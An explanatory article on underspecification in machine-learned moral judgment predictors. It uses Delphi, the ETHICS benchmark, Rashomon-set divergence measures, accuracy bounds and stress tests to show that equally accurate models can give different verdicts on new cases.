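# Underspecification in machine-learned moral judgment predictors

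## Moral judgment predictors and what their accuracy measures

A moral judgment predictor is a model that predicts the moral verdict people would give on a described action or situation. Some predictors are classifiers trained on labelled scenarios, and others are general language models prompted for a verdict. Researchers usually measure a predictor's quality by its held-out accuracy, the share of test cases it labels correctly when those cases come from the same source as the training cases. Two predictors can have the same held-out accuracy and still give opposite verdicts on an out-of-distribution case, one of a kind that is rare or absent in the training source.

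A training pipeline is the whole procedure (data, architecture, optimisation, model selection) that produces a predictor. Machine-learning researchers call a pipeline underspecified when it can produce many predictors that have equally good accuracy on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

Errors, divergences and indeterminacy are easy to confuse. A predictor makes an error when its verdict differs from the human label. Two predictors diverge when they give different verdicts on the same case, regardless of which is right. Indeterminacy is a property of concepts. A moral concept is determinate if it settles whether it applies in every case, old or new, apart from any borderline cases, and indeterminate if it leaves more than the borderline cases open. Two predictors can make the same error without diverging, and they can diverge on an unlabelled case, where there is no error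 to count. Whether errors or divergences tell us anything about concepts has to be argued, and the argument depends on what the published accuracy figures count.

### How a classifier learns verdicts

The classifier that Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethic-BERT*, trained on ethical scenarios is simple enough to show the steps. It starts from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. A scenario such as "I read my sister's diary" enters as a sequence of word pieces, and the network turns the sequence into a list of numbers, h. A final layer combines these numbers into one score and squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

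ŷ = σ(W·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The output ŷ serves as the probability that a label, say "wrong", applies. Training compares it with the human label y, which is 1 or 0, by means of a loss:

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)].

If people labelled the scenario "wrong", an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this with the next batch of scenarios. In Ethic-BERT, it adjusts the weights of the whole network, including the final layer.

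Nobody states a moral principle at any point in this procedure. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training cases, so two settings of the weights that give those cases the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other cases. The setting that training produces depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines those choices.

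To find out whether the classifier has done more than memorise, researchers keep some labelled cases out of training and measure the share it gets right. If these test cases are a random sample from the source, and nobody used them to choose among models, this share estimates the chance that the classifier will get the next case from that source right. With accuracy p on n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 93% on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. With 100,000 cases, the margin falls to less than a fifth of a point, but the estimate still applies only to cases from the same source. The average also does not show which cases the classifier gets wrong.

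### Delphi and the Norm Bank

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built the predictor Delphi in 2021 and opened it to the public as an online demo. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues first described it at length in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The peer-reviewed version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), adds newer language models for comparison, but its results for Delphi are those of the 2021 system.

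The training material is a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank, with 1.7 million entries (1,670,620 by the count in the preprint). Its makers collected few new judgments and mostly reworked existing datasets:

- Social Chemistry supplies most of the entries. Its authors took everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories, and had crowdworkers write rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run the blender at 5am.
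- Moral Stories supplies 144,000 entries. Crowdworkers wrote short narratives in which a character pursues a goal by a moral or an immoral action.
- The commonsense part of ETHICS, the benchmark that the next subsection covers, supplies 20,948 entries.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplies 28,242 entries. It consists of social media posts with annotations for offensiveness, and the Norm Bank recasts each post as the act of saying or posting it.

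A further 28,296 entries, from the Scruples dataset, each compare two situations. Jiang and colleagues leave out this comparison mode when they report Delphi's results.

Templates turn this material into questions and answers. For example, people had judged the action "change plans if there's a good reason" okay, and four templates produce entries that all carry that verdict. One leaves the action as it is, another makes it a question ("Can I change plans if there's a good reason?"), a third adds the situation that prompted it, and a fourth makes the action and situation together into a question. For the yes/no mode, the rule "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" becomes an entry with the answer yes. Heuristics then flip the judgment to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and pair it with the answer no. The makers also varied grammar, punctuation and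 capitals so that "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" would be treated the same.

The figure of 1.7 million therefore overstates how many separate judgments people made. Social Chemistry holds about 292,000 rules of thumb covering 104,000 situations. Templates expand these into some 1.45 million Norm Bank entries, which is 87% of the total and about five entries for each rule. The ETHICS entries likewise number about twice the 10,000 or so short scenarios they come from. This repetition trains a model to ignore differences of wording but adds no new kinds of cases.

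Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights). A team that included some of Delphi's developers had already trained T5-11B further on six benchmarks of common-sense questions to produce a model called UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for 400,000 update steps, which took about 72 hours, and used performance on a validation set to decide when to stop. Given a described action, Delphi generates text containing a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a statement, it generates agreement or disagreement and a matching phrase.

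Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's headline score of 92.8% as the rate at which its predictions match crowdworkers' labels on unseen Norm Bank examples. The breakdown in the 2021 preprint suggests a slightly different measure, the rate at which crowdworkers found Delphi's answers plausible. This is a weaker standard, since people can find an answer plausible even if they would have given a different one. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, for a sample of 1,000 test items in each mode. By majority vote, they accepted 91.2% of the phrases for described actions and 94.3% of those for yes/no statements, and 92.8% is the mean of the two.

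Delphi's agreement with the stored labels depends on how many classes the verdicts are divided into. Jiang and colleagues report 80.4% agreement when positive, discretionary and negative are separate classes, and 93.5% when positive and discretionary are combined. On yes/no statements, agreement is 98.0%. Always picking the most common class would give 40.6%, 66.1% and 50.0%, respectively. Most of Delphi's disagreements with the three-class labels are therefore between positive ("good") and discretionary ("up to you"), a boundary that Jiang and colleagues note is often unclear. All these figures come from the validation set, and agreement on the separate test set is nearly the same (79.6%, 92.7% and 98.1%).

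GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored more than 30 points below Delphi, but the two scores are different measures. GPT-3's 60.2%, obtained without examples in its prompt, is a mean of two classification scores. With 30 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8% on the human ratings. The journal version adds scores of 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both without examples. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how a 2026 language model would perform.

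Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The model reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the data, roughly 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with all of it. A thousandfold increase in labelled examples therefore removed about half of the remaining error. The most likely explanation is that the base model had already learned most of what the test cases require, either from its general training on text or from the common-sense benchmarks, and needed only a few examples to learn the answer format. The kind of example also mattered. Training on a mixture of bare actions ("speaking") and qualified ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for bare actions alone, even though the mixed set was one-seventh the size.

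Another comparison in the preprint bears more closely on underspecification. When Jiang and colleagues trained a version directly from T5-11B, skipping the UNICORN stage, it scored 80.4% on three classes, 93.3% on two and 98.0% on yes/no statements, compared with 80.4%, 93.5% and 98.0% for Delphi. The two versions therefore have almost the same held-out accuracy. The scores do not show how often they give different verdicts on the same case, because two models can each miss a different 7% of the cases.

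### Describing judgments and endorsing them

Jiang and colleagues set out to model what people judge with Delphi, and they publish the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgments in it. Although Delphi's answer "it's wrong" sounds like moral condemnation, on this descriptive reading it means "people like the annotators would call this wrong". The answer can therefore be accurate even where the annotators are mistaken.

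Delphi is modeled on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined collecting many people's judgments about many moral situations, then having a theorist formulate the patterns in them as general principles that extend to new situations. Delphi collects judgments on a scale that Rawls could not have attempted, and it returns verdicts on new situations. However, the trained network has no counterpart to the step in which someone writes down the principles for others to inspect. Rawls later held that principles of justice must also correct common judgments, and the journal version of the Delphi paper includes experiments with such added rules.

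The two readings differ in one of the group's own tests. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement by Delphi as evidence of bias, so they were judging it by what is right, whatever the annotators might have said. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Had the annotators shared the prejudice, Delphi would have described their views correctly and still been morally wrong. When the statements used "should have the right", the rate fell to 0.2%, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi was partly treating the original wording as a claim about how the world is.

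Counting an answer as an error means only that it differs from the human label, not that the label is right. This is also true of ETHICS, although its paper describes it as a test of knowledge of what should be. The agreement of a handful of annotators still decides which answers count as correct.

### The ETHICS benchmark

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built ETHICS as a test of how well language models predict widely shared moral judgments. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, four of which take their names from ideas in moral philosophy:

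- Justice. The model sees a reason for treating someone differently from usual, or a claim of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", and classifies it as reasonable or unreasonable.
- Deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. One character makes a request and another offers an excuse, or a speaker names a role and a supposed duty that goes with it. To "Could you walk my dog now?" the reply that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago counts as a reasonable excuse.
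- Virtue ethics. The model decides whether a character trait, such as honesty, fits what someone did in a scenario.
- Utilitarianism. The model ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person in them.
- Commonsense morality. A narrator describes what he or she did, and the model predicts whether people would call it clearly wrong. About 10,000 scenarios are one or two sentences long and come from crowdworkers; 11,000 longer ones come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

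Unlike the other parts, the utilitarian part has labels that are comparisons. The network assigns each scenario s a number U(s), and for a pair in which people prefer s₁ to s₂ the training loss is −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), which falls as U(s₁) − U(s₂) grows. Developers use the same form of loss to train reward models on human preferences between responses, then use those models to score a language model's outputs. A function that ranks most test pairs correctly can still get obvious ones wrong. RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the pairs correctly, but it gave "I won $100,000" a utility of 15.2 and "I won $101,000" a utility of 14.9.

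For most parts of the dataset, workers wrote similarly worded examples with opposite labels together. Such groups are called contrast sets, which are test cases made by slightly editing existing cases so that the correct label changes or stays the same in a known way. They make it harder for a model to predict the correct label from single words.

Other workers then relabelled the examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those without enough agreement. At least four of five workers had to agree on justice, deontology and short commonsense examples, and all three workers had to agree on virtue ethics examples. For utilitarianism, a majority of seven workers had to agree with every adjacent comparison in a set. Reddit posts needed at least 100 votes, with 95% on one side.

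The test cases come in two sets, the Test and the Hard Test. To make the Hard Test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models, distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on 80% of the candidate examples and recorded their loss on the remaining 20%. They repeated this five times with different splits, averaged the losses for each example, and chose the examples with the highest average loss. The Test is a sample of the rest, after another round of cleaning for consensus.

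In the original results, the figure before the slash is the percentage correct on the ordinary Test and the figure after it is the percentage on the Hard Test:

| Part | Random guessing | Word averaging | GPT-3 (few examples) | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
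| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 9.7 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 44.2 / 13.6 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 / 8.2 | 8.5 / 8.1 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 8.6 | 40.6 / 13.5 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 67.9 / 42.6 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 74.6 / 49.1 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 62.9 / 44.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 88.5 / 51.1 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |
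| Average | 24.2 / 24.2 | 33.5 / 22.2 | 39.3 / 32.3 | 51.6 / 24.0 | 56.1 / 27.7 | 68.0 / 44.1 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

Scores for justice, deontology and virtue ethics are low partly because a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a related group correctly. Random guessing gets all four yes/no questions in a group right one time in sixteen, so it scores 6.3% on justice and deontology. If errors were independent, ALBERT's 59.9% on justice would mean that it answered about 88% of the individual questions correctly.

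The commonsense row shows that scores on the ordinary Test are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are two points apart on the ordinary Test and twelve points apart on the Hard Test. BERT-large beats ALBERT by three points on the ordinary Test but trails it by eight on the Hard Test. This is partly because the Hard Test consists of examples that small models related to BERT and RoBERTa got wrong. That selection also helps to explain why GPT-3, which was not used to select the examples or trained on the dataset, loses only seven points on average, while BERT-base loses 28. The Hard Test is hard for a certain family of models, but its examples were not selected for being hard for people, and a wrong label would raise an example's loss just as a subtle scenario would.

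Hendrycks and colleagues also trained each model with every combination of two learning rates, two batch sizes and two training lengths, and reported the best result across all runs on each test set. This common practice makes the scores somewhat optimistic. A typical entry in the table was selected from up to eight predictors, and the published figures do not show how much those predictors' verdicts differed.

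More recent scores are higher. Mahadi and colleagues trained BERT-base with a higher learning rate and other changes, and report an average of 82.32% on the ordinary Test and an improvement of 15.28% on the Hard Test. Their average leaves out utilitarianism, one of the five parts. Over the other four, the BERT-base of 2020 averages 46% and ALBERT 68%. A 36-point gain for BERT-base from new training settings would be remarkable, and scoring the questions one by one instead of in groups would be enough to produce much of it. The two BERT-base averages are comparable only if both count groups in the same way. BERT is also a small model by present standards, so current systems may score higher.

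### What the labelled cases leave open

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples. They told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and the agreement thresholds removed many of the remaining disputes. Not all of them, though. If a share q of workers would call an act wrong and five workers answer independently, then the chance that at least four of them agree one way or the other is

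q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + (1 − q)⁵ + 5(1 − q)⁴q.

An act that 90% of people would condemn passes this filter 92% of the time. An act on which people split evenly still passes 37.5% of the time, or half as often if the five must agree with the writer's intended label. Some contested cases therefore enter the dataset with labels that make them look settled, but most are excluded.

A predictor trained on such data has had little chance to learn which cases people disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models' outputs were less certain for about 1,000 Reddit scenarios with nearly evenly split votes than for clear cases. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, BERT-large scored 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT 56%. A model's high confidence in a verdict is therefore weak evidence that people agree on it.

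The cases are also familiar. The Norm Bank covers topics such as relationships, work, manners, pets and money. Members of the public sent the Delphi demo more than four million queries, many of them about very different situations. Jiang and colleagues list "mass genocide for greater good" among the queries Delphi got wrong, and they say that the Norm Bank has too few cases that trade costs against benefits in this way. Any annotator would have judged this case without hesitation. It was missing because people who write about everyday situations do not think of it, and training on everyday situations does not rule out a predictor that gets it wrong. Jiang and colleagues did test Delphi on 259 situations they built by adding context to simple actions, and it did better than GPT-3.

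Short descriptions also leave out circumstances that can change the judgment. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, though Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a firefighter might do it to save someone. Annotators assumed the usual circumstances when they labeled the sentence, but those assumptions aren't in the text. The label is therefore consistent with both a rule against entering without permission and a rule against entering in order to steal. Some models also miss context in long scenarios. Ethic-BERT processes at most 128 word pieces of a scenario, while the Reddit stories can run to six paragraphs.

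The judgments also come from a narrow range of people. Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank's annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and ETHICS draws on English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Some predictions reflect this narrowness. For example, Delphi labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean.

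To measure one such difference, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense test scenario. The majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. The body of the paper attributes the mismatch to some cultural disagreement, while in the appendix they suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the cases. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, and it probably understates how much the two groups differ on moral questions in general, because the scenarios had already been filtered for consensus. It is still a useful benchmark for interpreting a model's accuracy, since the Indian annotators clearly have moral concepts and yet differed from the labels in 6% of cases. A model that scores in the low nineties could be fully competent but have slightly different standards, or it could be using a shallow rule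 that happens to work on everyday scenarios.

The philosophical form of this problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He then defines "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so a sceptic can ask what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along, and that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5. Moral labels can also fit two rules equally well, and the rules can be much less contrived. Suppose one rule condemns breaking a promise only when this leaves the promisee worse off, and another condemns breaking any promise. Suppose also that in every labelled scenario about a broken promise, the promisee is alive and loses something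 by it. Both rules then return every label correctly, and they get the same held-out accuracy because the held-out scenarios come from the same source. But if the promise was made to a man who has since died, and breaking it leaves nobody worse off, the first rule returns "okay" and the second returns "wrong".

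## How equally accurate predictors can differ: definitions, bounds and tests

How far two equally accurate predictors can diverge depends on how often their rules give different verdicts on the test cases. Suppose one predictor condemns an act exactly when it harms someone, and another exactly when it breaks a rule. In a test set of 1,000 scenarios, 980 involve both harm and rule-breaking (stealing a neighbour's bicycle) or neither (watering one's own plants). Of the other 20 acts, ten hurt someone without breaking a rule, such as opening a shop that ruins a competitor, and ten break a rule without hurting anyone, such as crossing an empty street at a red light. People's labels on these 20 match the first predictor in half the cases and the second in the other half.

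| Scenario | Number | Harm rule | Rule-breaking rule | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and a broken rule | 490 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Neither | 490 | okay | okay | okay |
| Harm only | 10 | wrong | okay | 5 wrong, 5 okay |
| Broken rule only | 10 | okay | wrong | 5 wrong, 5 okay |

A rule that condemns harmful acts and a rule that condemns rule-breaking each match 990 of 1,000 labels (99%), and they disagree on 2% of the cases. In a new set where half the scenarios involve only one of the two features, they disagree on 50%. A rule that condemns acts with either feature also scores 99% on the original set, and so does a rule that condemns only acts with both.

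The scores don't have to tie exactly. If the 20 labels had split 12 to 8, the scores would be 99.2% and 98.8%, and 1,000 cases are too few to measure that gap reliably.

### The set of near-optimal predictors

The general definition comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It starts from a function class F, the set of all predictors that the chosen type of model can represent. For a neural network, every setting of the weights gives a member of F. The training cases x and their labels y come from a distribution P, and the risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a fresh case from P:

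R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. F* is the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different members of F*. A test on held-out cases cannot distinguish them, because it estimates risk, which is nearly the same for all of them.

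Having many members in F* is a problem only when they have different inductive biases, meaning that they extend the training cases to new ones in different ways. Some differences are harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. The two settings fit the early data equally well, but the first gives a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second about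 1.5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of D, an arbitrary choice that did not affect the fit.

Large networks are prone to underspecification because they often have more adjustable weights than training examples, just as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations has many solutions. Delphi has several thousand times as many weights as training entries. D'Amour and colleagues also showed mathematically that, in a simplified network, two copies with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit the weaknesses of one copy, can triple that copy's error while barely affecting the other's.

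### When the data reward the wrong feature

Predictors can also fail on new cases because the most accurate predictor for the training source is wrong for its intended use. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a predictor that ignores them loses accuracy on the training source, even though the ink would be missing in use.

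Something similar could happen with moral labels. Suppose that when a Reddit forum voted that a poster was in the wrong, the poster usually added an apology to the post before researchers collected it. The most accurate predictors would rely on the apology, and they would all do badly on stories without one.

In structural failure, a predictor that uses the right feature has lower held-out accuracy than one that uses the wrong feature. In underspecification, a predictor that uses the right feature is in F*, but the pipeline may return a different member of F*. Repeated training runs can help to tell the two apart. Under structural failure, all runs should fail in much the same way, whereas an underspecified pipeline can return some predictors that fail and others that do not.

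However, similar failures across runs are weaker evidence than different ones. Harm might be easier for a network to learn than rule-breaking, perhaps because words like "hurt" signal it. Every run could then learn the harm rule even though the labels support both rules equally. To diagnose structural failure, a researcher also has to show that no predictor using the other feature reaches the same held-out accuracy.

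### Measuring how much competing predictors diverge

The usual name for a collection of similarly accurate predictors is a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, define it relative to a reference predictor f₀ and a tolerance ε:

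R(ε) = {f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε}.

Predictors can be compared by their error on held-out cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) instead uses error on the training data and includes every classifier whose error is within ε of the most accurate classifier's. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses no reference classifier and includes every predictor whose loss is at most ε. The same ε can therefore produce very different sets.

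Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the predictor that would do best in use. One option is to base the tolerance on a confidence interval, which suggests an ε of about 1.6 percentage points for a score of 93% on 1,000 cases.

Three measures describe how much the verdicts vary over n cases x₁, …, xₙ. In these measures, 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

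- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member of the set diverges from the reference: α = (1/n) Σᵢ max_f 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)].
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single member diverges from the reference: δ = max_f (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)].
- Pairwise disagreement is the share of cases on which two given predictors diverge, (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)]. For a larger group, researchers average it over all pairs.

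Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and two features, which can be adapted to moral judgment. Suppose 50 people promised to attend a meeting and 50 promised to stay away, and half of each group attended. Someone acted wrongly exactly when their conduct did not match their promise. A linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the sum with a threshold, cannot represent this rule. Its accuracy is at most 75%, and four classifiers reach that, each getting a different quarter of the cases wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. On every case, one of the four disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

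The same gap can occur in real data. Marx and colleagues studied predictions of whether defendants in the United States would be rearrested. The best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7%. Among linear classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, one gave a different prediction from the best classifier for 17% of people. For about 44% of people, at least one classifier in the set did so.

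For large networks, ambiguity over the whole Rashomon set is less useful. If F is flexible enough, it contains, for each test case, a predictor that differs from the reference only on that case. Such a predictor's error exceeds the reference's by at most 1/n, so any tolerance of 1/n or more puts it in the set and makes the ambiguity 100%. A training run would be unlikely to return most of these predictors. Pairwise disagreement among predictors that a pipeline has returned is a better guide to what its users might get.

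The maximum average over pairs depends on the number of predictors. If k of M predictors answer "wrong" about a case and the rest answer "okay", then k(M − k) of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs diverge. The average can reach 100% with two predictors but only 67% with three and 51% with fifty. A value of 50% from fifty predictors therefore means they split almost evenly on nearly every case.

These measures treat a verdict as a yes or a no, although most predictors output a probability. Hsu and Calmon point out that, with a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a conflict. Their measure, Rashomon Capacity, compares the probabilities for one case directly. It finds the weighting of the predictors that gives the largest average relative entropy (a measure of the difference between probability distributions) from a common centre. If that average is C bits, the capacity is 2^C. With two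 possible verdicts, it runs from 1, when all predictors give the same probability, to 2, when one is certain of "wrong" and another of "okay". Outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 give 1.0002, and outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 give 1.44.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) adapts the older terms to probabilities. It counts two predictors as disagreeing on a case when their probabilities differ by more than 0.05. Outputs of 0.60 and 0.95 therefore disagree although they lead to the same verdict, while outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 agree although they lead to opposite verdicts. The paper also computes ambiguity as the average gap between the highest and lowest probability for a case, and discrepancy as the largest average gap between two predictors. Its percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Marx and colleagues, even though the measures have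 the same names.

### Counting the ways to fit the data

Marx and colleagues define ambiguity and discrepancy on the training data. Underspecification matters more for cases unlike the training data, and Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, build those cases into their definition. They consider the largest subset H′ of a function class H that meets three conditions: every member has low risk on the training data, every member has low risk on the validation data, and any two members give different verdicts on nearly every out-of-distribution case. The degree of underspecification is the share of the function class that this subset takes up:

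vol(H′) / vol(H).

Volume here means the volume of the weight settings. The higher the ratio, the more the outcome of training depends on arbitrary choices.

The third condition is too strict if taken literally. Teney and colleagues state the definition for tasks with two labels, where at least two of any three predictors must agree on each case, so H′ could never contain more than two predictors that differ in their verdicts. The definition makes more sense as an ideal that practical methods approximate. Teney and colleagues train several models at once, with an added penalty that pushes them to respond to different features, and count how many reach low risk. On a task of answering questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image.

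They also define an "underspecification gap", the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform a task as desired. The size of the gap depends on what the predictor is for. In the example of harm and rule-breaking, the dataset lacks a consistent ruling on the cases that separate the two features. The missing rulings matter little to someone who will only use the predictor where the features coincide, but a great deal to someone who wants verdicts on harmless rule-breaking.

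### What held-out accuracy limits

Held-out accuracy does put a limit on divergence, but only for cases from the same source. Let f and g be predictors with error rates e₁ and e₂. Whenever they diverge on a case, they cannot both match its label, so at least one of them is in error. The share of cases on which they diverge therefore cannot exceed the two error rates added together:

P(f ≠ g) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

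Marx and colleagues prove the same inequality for training data. Since a member of the Rashomon set has an error of at most err(f₀) + ε, they conclude that discrepancy is at most 2·err(f₀) + ε. For the rearrest data this gives about 66%, far above the 17% they found. With only two possible verdicts, the rate of divergence is exactly

P(f ≠ g) = e₁ + e₂ − 2·P(both in error).

How often equally accurate predictors differ depends on how much their errors overlap. Two predictors with Delphi's headline error rate of 7.2% could differ on up to 14.4% of cases from the Norm Bank. They would differ on about 13.4% if their errors were independent, and on none if they made the same errors.

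The bound assumes that each case has one correct label. Agreement with the stored labels fits this assumption better than Delphi's headline score does, because people can find two conflicting answers plausible. If accuracy is measured by agreement with the stored labels, Delphi and the version trained without the UNICORN stage could disagree on up to 4% of yes/no statements, 13.2% of cases with two classes and 39.2% of cases with three.

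For a different source of cases, the bound needs an extra assumption. Let Q be the distribution of cases in the new domain, and suppose that no case is more than k times as frequent under Q as under P. Let A be the set of cases on which f and g diverge. Adding up the frequencies of the cases in A gives

Q(A) ≤ k·P(A) ≤ k(e₁ + e₂).

In the example of harm and rule-breaking, the scenarios that separate the two features make up 2% of the original set and 50% of the new one, so k is 25. Each rule has an error rate of 1%, so the bound is 25 × 2% = 50%, which is exactly the rate at which the rules disagree. No tighter bound therefore follows from the error rates and k alone. The bound also grows quickly with k. For two predictors with error rates of 7.2% each, it exceeds 100% once k reaches 7, and it then no longer rules out any level of disagreement.

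If the new domain contains cases that never occur in the training source, no value of k is large enough. Two predictors that make no errors on the training source could disagree on all of those cases. A larger held-out set from the same source would estimate e₁ and e₂ more precisely, but the bound still would not apply.

k is hard to determine because people seldom write the same scenario twice. Researchers can instead estimate how often broad kinds of case occur, such as harm without rule-breaking, but applying the bound to those estimates assumes that the cases within each kind are distributed the same way in both domains. If the harmful but permitted acts all involved business competition in the training source and medicine in the new domain, the bound could fail even if the estimated frequencies were correct.

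Researchers can also use the inequality to find a lower bound on error in a new domain without collecting any labels. If two predictors disagree on half the cases, and each case has one correct label, their error rates must add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is wrong on a quarter or more of the cases. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because, as Banerjee and colleagues note, predictors can agree and all be wrong.

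### Three kinds of stress test

Held-out accuracy leaves much of a predictor's behaviour untested, so researchers use stress tests, which are evaluations built to reveal that behaviour. A stress test starts with an explicit requirement, such as "the verdict should not change when the narrator's name does", and checks whether a predictor meets it on suitable inputs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types.

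A stratified test divides an existing test set by some feature and compares performance across the parts. In the example, both rules score 100% on the 980 scenarios where harm and rule-breaking coincide but 50% on the 20 where they don't, a weakness that can't be seen in the overall score of 99%. The test needs no new data, but the groups of interest are often small. With 20 cases, the margin of error around a score of 50% is about ±22 percentage points.

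A shifted test measures performance on a different distribution of cases. Researchers can produce one by altering the inputs systematically, for example by adding noise to images, or by collecting cases in another way. Two predictors can still get the same score on a shifted test while disagreeing on many cases. Suppose the new set in the example contains 1,000 scenarios, 500 of which separate harm from rule-breaking, and people's labels on those 500 again split evenly between the rules. Both predictors then score 75%, although they give opposite verdicts on half the set. If people in the new domain consistently followed the harm rule, the scores would be 100% and 50%. Researchers who want to measure divergence therefore need to record each predictor's verdict on each case as well as its average score.

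In a contrastive test, researchers make one or more controlled changes to a single scenario and compare a predictor's outputs across the resulting versions. The contrast sets in ETHICS are groups of such versions. In the stolen bicycle scenario, an edit might make the theft harmless by having the owner throw the bicycle away the night before, while a local rule still forbids taking discarded property. The harm rule's verdict then changes from "wrong" to "okay", while the rule-breaking rule's verdict stays "wrong". If the edit should leave the verdict unchanged, as a change of name should, the test needs no human label, because any change in the output fails the test. The difficulty is changing only one morally relevant feature at a time.

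### Detecting underspecification

To test whether a pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues use it to train several predictors, varying something that should not matter, such as the random seed. They confirm that the predictors have nearly the same held-out accuracy, then measure how much their results vary on a stress test. Wide variation would be evidence of underspecification. Low scores from every predictor would not be enough by themselves, because structural failure can also produce them.

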